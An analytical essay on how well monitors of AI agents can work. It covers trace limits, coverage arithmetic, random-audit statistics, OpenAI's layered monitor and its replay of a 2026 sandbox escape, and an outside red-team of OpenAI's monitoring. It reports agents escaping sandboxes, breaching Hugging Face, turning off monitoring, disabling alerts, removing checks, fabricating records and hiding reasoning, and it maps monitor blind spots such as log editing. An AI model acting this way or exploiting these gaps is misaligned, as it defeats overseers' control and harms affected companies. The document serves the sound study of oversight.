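Some requirements can't be judged from one execution, even if the monitor records every detail of it. Suppose an agent reads a customer's account balance and later reports on a public status page that it ran seven tests. The page reveals something about the customer only if the agent would have run a different number of tests for a different balance, such as three for a lower one. The complete record could be the same whether or not this is true, because it shows only what the agent did with the actual balance.

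Schneider makes this point about information flow generally, and *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2008) defines the formal concept. A hyperproperty is a set of properties, each of which is a set of executions. To check a hyperproperty, an observer has to consider the collection of executions the system can produce, because checking each execution separately isn't enough.

A monitor can still detect some leaks from a single trace, such as when the agent pastes the customer's record into an outgoing message. An operator can also enforce a stricter rule that a single execution can violate, such as Schneider's ban on sending after reading a file, but this would also block many harmless messages. Testers can run the agent repeatedly with different balances and compare what it publishes. Because a language model's output varies between runs even with the same input, they would need enough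 runs to tell whether what the agent publishes depends on the balance or differs by chance.

Violations that arise from coordination between agents can usually be detected from a recorded trace, if the trace covers all the agents involved. Suppose one agent copies customer records into a shared folder, as its task allows, and a second agent, whose task is to send the folder's contents to a supplier, does so. Neither agent's log shows a violation, but the merged log shows customer data leaving the company. "Customer data never leaves" is an ordinary safety property, so checking it doesn't require knowing what the agents would have done in other circumstances.

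Joining logs is still hard in practice. The records need common identifiers and a reliable order, which Ferrando's framework assumes a central event layer will supply. When agents belong to different companies, each company may have only some of the records. The Indian Express quotes Chetan Arora of Monash University as saying that in this case "half of what's happening is on someone else's system". The obstacle is then access to data, which contracts between companies may improve more than better detection software would.

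### The behaviours that monitors are likely to miss

Arora lists four kinds of behaviour that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss. They run into quite different limits.

| Behaviour | Can a trace reveal it? | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic | Yes, as a safety property over a long history | Memory across sessions and a limit on attempts |
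| Coordination visible only at group level | Yes, from joined logs | Every agent's log, with shared identifiers and a reliable order |
| An agent editing its own activity logs | Not if the edited log matches that of an innocent run | A record that the agent can't change |
| An authorised tool used for an unintended purpose | Only if the purpose affects something recorded | Signals that bear on the purpose and an exact limit on permitted use |

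Slow attempts are hard to detect mainly because the monitor must remember earlier sessions. A rule such as "no more than five refused requests for the same data in 30 days" is easy to state and check, but a reviewer model that reads one session at a time restarts the count with each session. Schneider observed that some safety properties need memory that grows as execution continues, though he expected the policies of real systems to need only a modest amount.

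Log editing violates an assumption the theory depends on. Schneider's result requires that the monitor's input corresponds to what the program did and that the program can't interfere with the monitor. If an agent can rewrite a harmful record to match a harmless one, a monitor that reads only those records can't distinguish the two cases. With network logs that the agent can't alter, the monitor would be able to distinguish them again.

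On the misuse of authorised tools, Arora stresses missing rules more than missing data. A monitoring system, he says, "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against", and many organisations never specify what their agents may do. His example is an OpenAI agent that was gathering public data on medical spending in Australia. When a government website refused it access by one route, it tried another. Arora argues that the monitoring system should have treated this pattern as a warning sign. A rule to detect it would have the same simple form as Schneider's ban on sending after reading, and the trace would contain the evidence as long as it recorded both the refusal and the new attempt. But an agent may also have an innocent reason to try again, such as an expired password, so an operator would probably want the rule to trigger a review instead of a shutdown.

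Arora also describes a slower change, in which an agent gains access to more tools over time and nobody reassesses whether it still needs them. Each grant may be legitimate, so a monitor would need a limit on the total to detect this. There seems to be little research on this kind of change. Mirto and colleagues found only 14 papers on temporal validity, the question of whether evidence about an agent still holds as its memory, software and workflows change.

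### Does 99% coverage fail over many actions?

A quite different argument holds that monitoring fails through sheer repetition. McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, supposes that a monitor covers 99% of the pathways through which an agent can affect the world. If each action is independent, the chance that at least one of n actions falls in the gap is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

That gives 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000. Agents often take that many actions in a task, so McCann calls such a monitor "structurally inadequate" for them.

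The arithmetic is correct, but the formula gives the chance of an unseen action, and most unseen actions are harmless. Over 1,000 actions about 10 go unseen, and they may all be requests to read a file. The risk depends on two further quantities: the chance p that an action is harmful, and the share g of harmful actions that fall in the gap. If harmful actions occur independently, the chance of at least one unseen harmful action is

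1 − (1 − pg)ⁿ

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful. Without a monitor, a run of 1,000 actions would have a 9.5% chance of containing at least one unseen harmful action. In every row below, the monitor sees 99% of all actions.

| Share of harmful actions that fall in the gap (g) | Chance of an unseen harmful action in 1,000 actions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 4.9% |
| 100% | 9.5% |

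If g is 1% and harm is spread evenly, the monitor exposes 99% of the harm, however many actions the agent takes. McCann is right that the remaining risk accumulates, reaching 9.5% after 100,000 actions. But any risk above zero accumulates this way, and without a monitor it would reach 9.5% after only 1,000 actions. If all the harm lies in the gap, the monitor exposes none of it, despite its 99% coverage.

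The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because real gaps tend to be systematic. Monitors usually miss actions because they aren't connected to some tool, team or machine, so they miss everything that happens there. Suppose the coding agent uses an unmonitored deployment tool in one task out of 100, and uses it for all 1,000 actions in that task. The monitor still misses 1% of actions overall, but the chance that a given task contains an unseen action falls from 99.996% to 1%, and the monitor misses the whole of the affected task. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, too, the monitors were missing from a whole workload.

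The share of pathways that have monitors can differ from the share of actions that are monitored. If one pathway in 100 lacks a monitor, that pathway might carry none of the agent's actions or half of them.

As with workload coverage, g depends partly on whether the company monitored its riskiest work first. Blocking can also push harm towards the gap, since an agent refused on a monitored route may try an unmonitored one. The size of g can't be derived from theory, but replays and random audits can help estimate it. Unlike random misses, a systematic gap may be closed with a single new connection once someone finds it.

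Even a monitor that covers 100% of pathways can misclassify the actions it records. According to The Indian Express, METR adds that a human reviewer may wrongly clear an action that the monitor flagged.

McCann proposes building agents so that code can only request an effect, and a single checkpoint carries out or refuses each request. The argument for this design relies partly on Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. McCann infers that no runtime monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will break a policy. But a monitor that holds each tool call doesn't have to predict the next action, because the harness sends it the request before the action happens. McCann largely accepts this, but calls such a system a "governance boundary" rather than a monitor.

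The proposed design would be an improvement because it would remove unmonitored pathways, although McCann acknowledges that most existing agent frameworks would need rebuilding. The design wouldn't have prevented Tuesday's package server failure, because the checkpoint would have confirmed that the agent had permission and allowed the download request.

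## Tests of monitors by replay and random audit

Theory can identify events that a monitor will never observe, but measuring how many of the observable events it catches requires tests. OpenAI uses two relevant methods, replay and random audit. A replay runs a monitor over the records of a past incident to check whether and when it would have raised an alert. A random audit takes a closer look at a sample of the activity that a monitor let through.

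### OpenAI's layered monitor

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes an internal monitor with four automated layers followed by a human response. The early layers use little computing power on each case, and the later ones use more.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI tunes to catch as many cases as possible, even if that causes false alarms. Flagged cases go to layer 1, a model that checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. According to Diario TI, this model has the same context the agent had when it acted.

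If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over in layer 2. It can read transcripts from the monitored agent's whole history, run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence, and look up the purpose of an evaluation, since an agent that attacks a server may be doing so as part of a security test. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for events that may need intervention, such as an agent leaving its sandbox, and the alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

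Layer 3 applies only to sensitive workloads. It draws on information from earlier incidents as well as the network logs and telemetry, and the security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. Alignment reviewers also compare reports across cases to find recurring patterns. In workloads without layer 3, the security investigator in layer 2 can alert people directly.

NDTV Profit reports that high-priority alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes when paging is on, and that some critical alerts pause the workload automatically. But false alarms are too common to keep paging on at all hours for every workload, so alert handling varies. Codex, in the table below, is OpenAI's coding agent.

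| Internal workload | First automated check | When alerts can page someone |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training runs | Reviewing model | At any hour |
| Internal use of Codex | Reviewing model | Paging is off |
| Other monitored traffic | Activation probes | In working hours |

### Replaying the July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their sandbox during a cybersecurity evaluation and later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After strengthening its monitor, OpenAI ran it on the recorded behaviour. In the replay, the monitor alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes the warning "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity", according to The Tribune. Diario TI reports that nobody outside the company has published a check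 of the replay.

The replay shows that the records contained enough information to reveal the escape and that the current monitor can find it quickly. Neither was guaranteed, since some harmful events leave the same record as harmless ones.

The replay is much weaker evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI strengthened the monitor after this one, knowing what had happened. Engineers with that knowledge can adjust the reviewer's instructions, the choice of logs and the alert thresholds until the known incident triggers an alert, and they may do some of this unintentionally. Diario TI gives an example of how tuning can affect results. In OpenAI's tests, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors built on two sibling models, Terra and Luna, but OpenAI acknowledges that part of the advantage came from optimising the monitor's prompt for Sol. A monitor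 tuned on one incident could similarly do better on that incident than on the next.

The incident also belonged to a class that OpenAI now looks for, since sandbox escapes are among the events its security investigators try to find. The replay therefore tests recall within a listed class and does not measure how much harm falls outside the list. Some failures take forms that few testers would think to stage. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. OpenAI has written that "unknown unknowns" arise only once models encounter the full range of real-world use.

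A replay of a single incident doesn't measure false alarms either. A monitor that raised an alert in every session would have passed in less than 30 minutes. Readers would need to know how often the monitor raises alerts on ordinary traffic at the same settings to interpret the result. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's post gives no numerical detection rates. The restrictions on paging suggest that false alarms are a burden.

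Even without hindsight, one success would be weak evidence of high recall. If a monitor has recall r and incidents are independent, it catches n incidents in a row with probability rⁿ. A monitor with 5% recall would catch a single incident one time in 20, so one success rules out only recall below 5%, at 95% confidence. Ten successes out of ten would rule out recall below about 74%. To show that recall is at least 95%, a developer would need 59 successes and no failures on incidents that resemble future ones and were not used to tune the monitor.

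The replay also didn't test whether a lead of 30 hours is long enough for a person to respond. The July incident began in an evaluation. If alerts from evaluations page people only during working hours, an alert sent at 6 p.m. on a Friday might wait until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later, unless it automatically pauses the workload. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes, which would probably help more in this case than a faster detector.

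A live detection in September is better evidence in one respect, because nobody could have used a record of the event to prepare the monitor. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the event was similar in kind to the July escape. People also learned of it because the monitor caught it, so it can't show how many similar events the monitor missed.

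### Making the tests less dependent on hindsight

OpenAI tests its monitor on simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts as well as old incidents. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, the simulations include attempts by advanced agents to evade or disable the monitor. An agent in a simulated attack can change its behaviour in response to the monitor, which the agents in the July records couldn't do because the monitor wasn't running at the time.

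Testers still have to think of the attacks, and OpenAI uses auditor agents for part of this work. An auditor changes a task or its environment and uses the model's response to plan its next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Once people have validated a finding, OpenAI can turn it into a fixed test and check whether its safeguards would have detected the behaviour. The search tests more situations than a list of past incidents would, but it finds only what the auditor recognises as misbehaviour.

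A developer can also use replayed conversations to predict how often a new model will misbehave in real use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI researchers did this for GPT-5.4. They took real, anonymised conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and counted misbehaviour in 20 categories. They fixed their estimates before they could look at data from real use. Across four models, the method correctly predicted whether a category would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. These figures cover only categories whose frequency changed significantly, and the researchers analysed the three older models after the results were known.

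That experiment measured how often models misbehave, not how often a monitor notices, but the same approach would work for monitors. OpenAI could freeze a version of its monitor, record the recall it expects, and score that version on every incident discovered over the next six months, including those that staff or outsiders find first. If the monitor missed most of the incidents that other people found, a perfect score on the replayed July records would be weak evidence of its recall.

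### Rerunning a task instead of a recording

OpenAI published another replay on 20 July, for the long-running model that had posted its results to a public repository. The company let the model work again, with new safeguards in place, in a small set of internal environments where it had earlier pursued misaligned actions, rather than feeding an old transcript to a new monitor. OpenAI reports, without giving counts, that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that it judged all the missed ones to be low in severity.

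Such a rerun can show how an agent and its safeguards affect each other. When the monitor pauses a session, it stops whatever the agent would have done next, and testers can see how much harm that prevents. But events change between runs. OpenAI notes that the model may not pursue the same misaligned action again, because its output is partly random and the environment is imperfectly reconstructed.

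A before-and-after comparison is hard to interpret when the model behaves differently in the reruns. Suppose a model misbehaved in ten original sessions and the old monitor caught two of them. In the reruns, the model repeats the original action in six sessions, does something else wrong in two and behaves well in two. The new monitor catches five of the eight misbehaving sessions. Its recall is about 63%, compared with 20% for the old monitor, but the two figures come from different events, and some of the rerun events may have been easier to catch. To separate the effect of the new monitor from the effect of the changed events, the testers could also run the old monitor on the eight new transcripts.

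OpenAI had also worked on the model, for example by training it to remember instructions over long sessions. If the reruns used the retrained model, part of the improvement may have come from milder misbehaviour rather than better monitoring.

The severity judgements also deserve some caution. In one missed case, the model started a second coding session with a less restrictive setting than it needed. In another, it noticed that a resource had disappeared, began exploring other machines, and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. The third was the attempt, mentioned earlier, to end every process it could. Two of the three might have been more serious if the attempts had succeeded. Grading misses by their actual outcome credits the monitor for failed logins and time-outs that it did not cause.

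OpenAI faces a related difficulty when it simulates agents' work for other tests. One model acts as the agent while another makes up the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the code and the tool calls from the original session. This lets the agent depart from the original session. But an inconsistent response can reveal that the environment is artificial, and a model that notices may behave differently.

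### Auditing what the first screen passes

Replays start from events that someone has already found. To look for others, OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that its probes don't flag. Diario TI reports that the company is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment.

An invented example shows how much such a sample can reveal. Suppose the probes pass one million items in a month, where an item is a short stretch of an agent's activity. The company picks 50,000 of them at random. The reviewing model and the investigators examine these and confirm three cases of misconduct. Each item had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so each case found represents about 20 among the million:

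estimated misses = 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60

Because the sample contained only three missed items, the 95% interval for the total number missed is wide, from about 12 to about 175. If the probes had missed only 12 items, the sample would contain 0.6 of them on average, and three or more only about 2.5% of the time. If they had missed 175, the sample would contain nearly nine on average, and three or fewer about 2.5% of the time.

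The company can use this to estimate the probes' recall. Suppose the probes also flagged 240 items that month that proved to be real misconduct. With 60 misses, their recall would be 240 out of 300, or 80%. Across the whole interval, recall ranges from about 58% to 95%.

An audit that finds no misses doesn't show that there were none. If the probes missed K items, each has a 95% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all of them stay out is about 0.95 to the power K. That chance falls below 5% when K reaches 59. After a clean audit, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the probes missed fewer than about 60 items. Sixty is also the best estimate of the number missed when the audit finds three.

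The general version of this result is the rule of three. If a share p of all items is bad, the chance that n random items include no bad ones is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The chance that n random checks find nothing is about 5% when np is the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. So when n random checks find nothing, the true share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 50,000 checks of a million items, that limit is 60 items. The earlier limit on data thefts after a year without alerts contains a 3 for the same reason. The rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, while the interval from 12 to 175 splits it between two. Splitting the risk here would raise the limit from 60 to a little over 70.

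For a given number of items, the company can lower the limit only by auditing more of them.

| Share of the million items audited | Items to examine | Misses that a clean audit rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 or more |
| 5% | 50,000 | 59 or more |
| 10% | 100,000 | 29 or more |
| 25% | 250,000 | 11 or more |
| 50% | 500,000 | 5 or more |

The company might reasonably accept 58 possible misses if each is a small misstatement to a user, but a clean 5% audit offers little reassurance if even one of them could be the start of an escape.

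A random sample is better at finding long incidents than brief ones. If an agent misbehaves in a single item, the audit has a 5% chance of including that item. If the misconduct is spread over 14 items, the chance of including at least one is about 51%, and with 59 items it is about 95%. The sample would therefore probably include part of an incident in which an agent works against its restrictions for hours, but miss one in which an agent copies a credential in a single step. Because a long incident can also contribute several items to the sample, the company should check whether its three finds came from one session. If they did, they are evidence of one incident, and the interval from 12 to 175 understates the uncertainty about how many incidents there were.

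The company could also sample risky activity more heavily. Suppose it audits 20% of the items in which an agent holds a credential for a live database and 1% of the rest. Each problem found in the first group then represents five cases, and each one found in the second represents 100. The company can therefore still estimate the total while auditing a larger share of the items where a missed problem would do the most harm.

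### Misses that the audit doesn't count

In the example, the audit found three cases because the reviewing model recognised them. Suppose the reviewer recognises only a share s of the misconduct put before it. The estimate then becomes

estimated misses = 3 ÷ (0.05 × s)

If s is 0.5, the estimate rises from 60 to 120, and if s is 0.1, it rises to 600. The limit after a clean audit rises in the same proportion. For a kind of harm that the reviewer doesn't recognise, s is zero and the audit sets no limit, however many items it includes. For example, the download that crashed the package server looked like an ordinary request, so neither the probes nor the reviewer would flag it, and the audit would record no miss.

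The probes and the reviewer use different signals, so the audit is partly independent of the probes. A probe might miss a deception that is plain from the agent's written reasoning. But both can still miss the same behavior, for instance if their designers started from the same list of threats. If neither flagged anything, that would then be weak evidence that nothing happened.

The value of s also changes as models change. OpenAI reports a decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, so a reviewer that recognised 80% of the misconduct in one model's transcripts may recognise a smaller share in its successor's. The number of finds would then fall even if the new model behaved no better, and a company that watched only that number could mistake the drop for better behaviour.

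Training can have the same effect. If a model earns less reward when its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the reasoning while continuing the misconduct. OpenAI says it has observed this, so when a training sample triggers a misalignment monitor, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training. This removes one incentive to hide reasoning, but it doesn't help the reviewer with a model that already reveals less for other reasons.

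An operator could estimate s by planting known misconduct among the audited items, but planted cases have the same weakness as replays, because they resemble what the testers already know. People could also read a sample of the passed items. If they read 500 and found nothing, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 6,000 misses in the million, a hundred times the limit from the automated audit. To match that limit they would have to read 50,000 items, which would take one person more than four years of full-time work at ten minutes per item. Human readers would be more useful for discovering kinds of failure that the automated reviewer doesn't recognise than for counting them.

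An agent's users can also provide evidence. OpenAI has described a method of searching real conversations for signs from users, sometimes unconscious, that the model failed them. These signs could expose failures that looked acceptable to the reviewer. They are less likely to help when an agent works alone for hours or when the harm falls on a team outside the conversation.

Frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes, so the random sample includes nothing from them. NDTV Profit attributes the exemption to "the sensitivity of the probes". These workloads get closer scrutiny in one way, because all their monitored activity goes to the reviewing model, including anything the probes would have missed. But the 5% audit can't measure what the reviewer misses in them. To measure that, OpenAI would need the investigating agents or people to examine a second sample, drawn from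 activity the reviewer passed.

The sample also excludes every workload that has no monitor. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), a proposal for independent evaluators who work inside AI companies, distinguishes the claim that monitors cover all of a developer's internal deployments from the claim that they would detect a rogue deployment if one occurred. The 5% audit provides some evidence for the second claim but none for the first. Even an audit of all monitored activity would have missed the unmonitored evaluation in which the July incident began.

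## Audits and surveys of how much activity is monitored

To measure workload coverage, an auditor has to know everything a company's agents did, whether or not it was monitored, and usually only the company can supply that information. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let two outside researchers examine it.

### The pilot review at OpenAI

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the work of two researchers, one each from the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research, inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Their main aims were to estimate how much agent activity the company's system monitored and to find out whether agents could in principle disable or subvert it. They had access to OpenAI's code, internal documentation, and the prompts and configuration of its misalignment monitor, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and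 engineers.

CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that between 75% and 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) limits this figure to agent traffic through the Responses API, an interface that lets software send requests to OpenAI's models. It also describes the estimate as substantially uncertain, so the true share could be below 75% or above 94%. For internal use of Codex, the estimate was 99.2%.

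The gap therefore ranged from about 6% to 25% for the Responses API and was about 0.8% for Codex. Eligible traffic can still go unread if a monitor crashes or reads only a sample, so the eligibility figures are best taken as upper limits on what the system examined.

The researchers also found several new vulnerabilities that agents could in principle have used to avoid monitoring or get around restrictions. OpenAI has since told METR that it patched all those affecting its production safeguards. METR hasn't evaluated that claim, which doesn't cover any vulnerabilities affecting other parts of the system.

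The estimate describes the monitoring system up to 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) quotes METR as saying that the exercise did not establish "the expanded system's current coverage". The figures were three months old when METR published its post on 22 October.

### From traffic to harm

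A share of traffic isn't a share of harm. Let w be the share of activity that has a monitor, and let k be the rate of harmful events in unmonitored activity divided by the rate in monitored activity. The share of harmful events that occur where a monitor could see them is then

P(monitored) = w ÷ (w + k(1 − w))

The table applies this formula to the two ends of the Responses API range and to the Codex figure. The values of k are invented.

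| Harm rate in unmonitored activity, relative to monitored (k) | w = 75% | w = 94% | w = 99.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 86% | 97% | 99.6% |
| The same | 75% | 94% | 99.2% |
| 3 times as high | 50% | 84% | 97.6% |
| 10 times as high | 23% | 61% | 92.5% |

There is some reason to think k was below 1, because before the expansion OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on high-risk internal deployments and frontier training. However, the July incident began in an unmonitored evaluation. One event is weak evidence about a rate, but it shows that not all of the unmonitored work was harmless.

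Even if harm is spread evenly across workloads, monitoring more of them can't raise coverage above the product of the other four shares. At the hypothetical company with 1,000 harmful events a year, that product is about 0.39. Coverage would be 0.29 if 75% of the harmful events occurred in monitored workloads, 0.37 if 94% did, and 0.39 if every workload were monitored.

### What the reviewers could publish

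The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had both researchers accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and let OpenAI redact sensitive information. They could not independently disclose the redactions, as they could in some earlier evaluations, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything from the summary. Both groups expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

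Publishing the percentage of activity monitored, with an explanation of which traffic the researchers counted, would let outsiders compare one audit with the next. AI companies are legitimately concerned that evaluators who work inside several firms could carry proprietary information to a rival. A list of monitoring weaknesses could also help an attacker. Neither concern obviously applies to the percentage or the explanation.

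METR had taken part in a similar exercise at Anthropic, with similar limits on disclosure. METR (2026) wrote in March that Anthropic received a 26-page report and some METR staff received a redacted version. The exercise found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched. METR judged that none of them severely undermined the major claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report for its model Claude Opus 4.6. The exercise also produced recordings of agents carrying out covert attacks, which Anthropic can use to test later versions of its monitors.

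A single audit goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements for AI companies to take regularly. One covers how well companies oversee their agents and can intervene in what the agents do. Anthropic includes a snapshot of its own figures and plans to give independent evaluators inside the company enough access to track such metrics. If outsiders checked a figure like this every few months, they could see whether monitoring keeps pace with the growth in agents' work, which the OpenAI pilot couldn't show.

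### The scope OpenAI has claimed since August

OpenAI described its expanded monitoring in August, after the July incident and early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the monitoring at that time included reinforcement learning (RL), training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards, and its scope depended on how capable the model was and whether it used tools. The October claim comes from Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, and the November claim comes from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

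| Date | What OpenAI said it monitored | What the wording leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | All RL training and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol; all use of Astra with tools | Weaker models; work without tools |
| Late October 2026 | All frontier RL runs and evaluations; internal use of Codex | Models below the frontier; internal use outside Codex |
| 18 November 2026 | Frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools | Some external settings; possibly some internal use without tools |

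These statements don't show that coverage rose from 75% or 94% to 100%, because the reviewers estimated a share of traffic, whereas OpenAI lists the kinds of work its monitoring includes. The lists also use different terms, and a kind of work missing from one may still have been monitored. For example, OpenAI screens some other internal traffic with activation probes.

The capability threshold makes sense for a threat such as a model hiding its intentions, since weaker models are presumably worse at that. It makes less sense for accidents, because even a much older model can delete a live billing table if it has the wrong credential, and any agent can overload a shared server by requesting enough large packages.

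Workloads that agents start themselves can also go unmonitored. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI has seen several agents launch new deployments with monitoring turned off, even though the agents themselves were monitored. OpenAI intends to demand a safety case for the monitoring of each type of workload. Workloads that don't meet the requirement would shut down automatically, so they couldn't run unobserved. This would still depend on OpenAI recognising every new workload as one that needs a monitor.

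Without reading any transcripts, an outside evaluator could test a company's claim that all its agents are monitored. Every agent runs on some computer, so the evaluator could draw a random sample of jobs from the records of what ran on the company's processors and check whether each job had a working monitor. If all 300 jobs in a sample had one, the rule of three would put the share of jobs without one below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The evaluator would need records that don't depend on the monitoring system, because records that do could omit the unmonitored jobs.

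### What practitioners told NIST

OpenAI builds its own models and runs many of its agents on systems it controls, but most organisations that use AI don't. The best account of their difficulties with monitoring comes from Rao and colleagues at NIST. They drafted their monitoring categories from 23 papers that either described monitoring in real use or advanced the measurement of deployed systems. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops with about 200 outside experts from universities and industry, and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The team expanded its reading to 87 papers by following citations and collecting suggestions from participants.

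The organisers asked participants about gaps in current monitoring, barriers to doing it well and open questions. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme into the six categories and into types of challenge. The team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. The reviewers worked from notes, so the quotations are close but not exact.

Both the workshops and the papers covered operational and compliance monitoring less than the other categories. Security was more prominent in the papers, while human factors were more prominent in the workshops. The challenges specific to a single category are also spread unevenly across the categories.

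| Category | Gaps and barriers listed |
|---|---|
| Human factors | 6 |
| Functionality | 5 |
| Large-scale impacts | 3 |
| Operational | 2 |
| Compliance | 2 |
| Security | 1 |

Security comes last partly because Rao and colleagues moved many of its problems, such as how to report flaws and incidents, to a separate list of challenges that apply to every category. The low figure for operational monitoring is harder to interpret. Companies have monitored ordinary servers for decades, and participants may have raised few problems because existing tools work well. People who specialise in monitoring AI may also not consider outages their responsibility. At the payments company, the infrastructure team would then see the package server fail, and the AI team would see an agent making permitted requests, but nobody would connect the two. We can't tell from counts of quotations which explanation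 is right, or how many organisations monitor anything.

The participants weren't a random sample either. People who attend a government workshop on monitoring probably care about it more than most, so monitoring elsewhere may well be worse. When the workshops took place, more than a year before the review at OpenAI, agents generally worked for much shorter periods.

Still, participants described some usefully specific problems, including fragmented logging. The parts of an AI system often run on separate machines, each with its own records, and communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant. Suppose the coding agent requests a package and the server fails three seconds later. If the server's clock runs five seconds behind the agent's, the merged log puts the failure two seconds before the request, and an investigator could wrongly rule out the agent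 as the cause.

Third-party applications create a different problem. One participant said of their providers that "we just don't have visibility into what they will do with our data". Another said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' releases and check that the organisation could monitor new features before using them. Even if a company reviews a customer-service product thoroughly, a routine update might later add an AI agent that no one at the company decided to deploy.

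Staff may use AI services without their employer's knowledge, through personal accounts or on their own devices, even when the organisation provides approved tools. This makes the organisation's workload coverage look higher than it is. If the payments company monitors 950 of the 1,000 agent sessions it knows about, it will report 95%. If its staff run another 250 sessions through personal accounts, the true figure is 76%. The company could improve its approved tools so that fewer people go elsewhere. It could also search its network logs for connections to AI services, but those logs wouldn't show what someone did on a phone at home.

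### What wider monitoring costs

OpenAI's August figures include one of the few public estimates of monitoring's computing overhead. According to Help Net Security, the monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors, and the amount varies between training and evaluation workloads. If a company spends $100 million a year on running agents and monitors 75% of that work at this rate, monitoring costs it $15 million. Monitoring the rest would cost another $5 million. If the company already monitored 94% of the work, monitoring the rest would cost $1.2 million.

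Based on these sums, computing power alone seems a weak reason to leave the remaining workloads unmonitored, at least at a company that already has the system. Those workloads may be expensive to monitor for other reasons, for example if each one runs on unusual software that engineers have to connect separately. A small company without a monitor would also have to pay to build or buy one. Workshop participants told NIST that some organisations avoid comprehensive monitoring because of its cost, and that suppliers have little incentive to add monitoring features unless customers will pay for them.

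Storage costs depend heavily on which signals an operator keeps. If 10,000 agent sessions a day each leave five megabytes of text, a year of traces takes up about 18 terabytes, which is easily affordable. Activations are far larger. A hypothetical model with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers, generates two megabytes of activations for every token, a fragment of text about four characters long. Keeping them all would take roughly 500,000 times as much space as the text. OpenAI's activation classifiers inspect every token as the model produces it, so OpenAI can use this information without storing it all. But if nobody kept the activations, a better probe developed next year can't be run on this year's work.

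Operators also have to decide how long to keep what they store. Rao and colleagues note that detecting gradual changes in performance requires extra logging and long periods of observation. Detecting slow, repeated attempts to reach forbidden data requires the same, so a company can't do it if it deletes its traces every week.

Keeping agents' traces for a long time conflicts with privacy, because a trace may contain a customer's address, an employee's medical appointment or the full text of a confidential contract. Removing names doesn't always solve this, since the times and details of an agent's activities can identify the person it worked for. Anthropic's Clio, a tool that summarises how people use the company's models, reduces the risk by reporting patterns across many conversations, but its developers acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail. A summary might show that agents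 often query billing databases but omit the one query that copied a customer's records. An operator could let an automated monitor read everything and show people only the flagged parts, but reviewers would then have less context for deciding whether an alert was false.

That decision takes time, and people can't keep up with agents that work quickly and in large numbers. If the payments company runs 40,000 sessions a month and the monitor flags 1% of them, its staff have 400 cases to read, which takes 100 hours at 15 minutes each. If the company extended the monitor to unfamiliar workloads, it would probably raise more false alarms, and the review time would grow faster than the number of sessions. Participants also reported difficulty hiring qualified people and training existing staff. One warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence".

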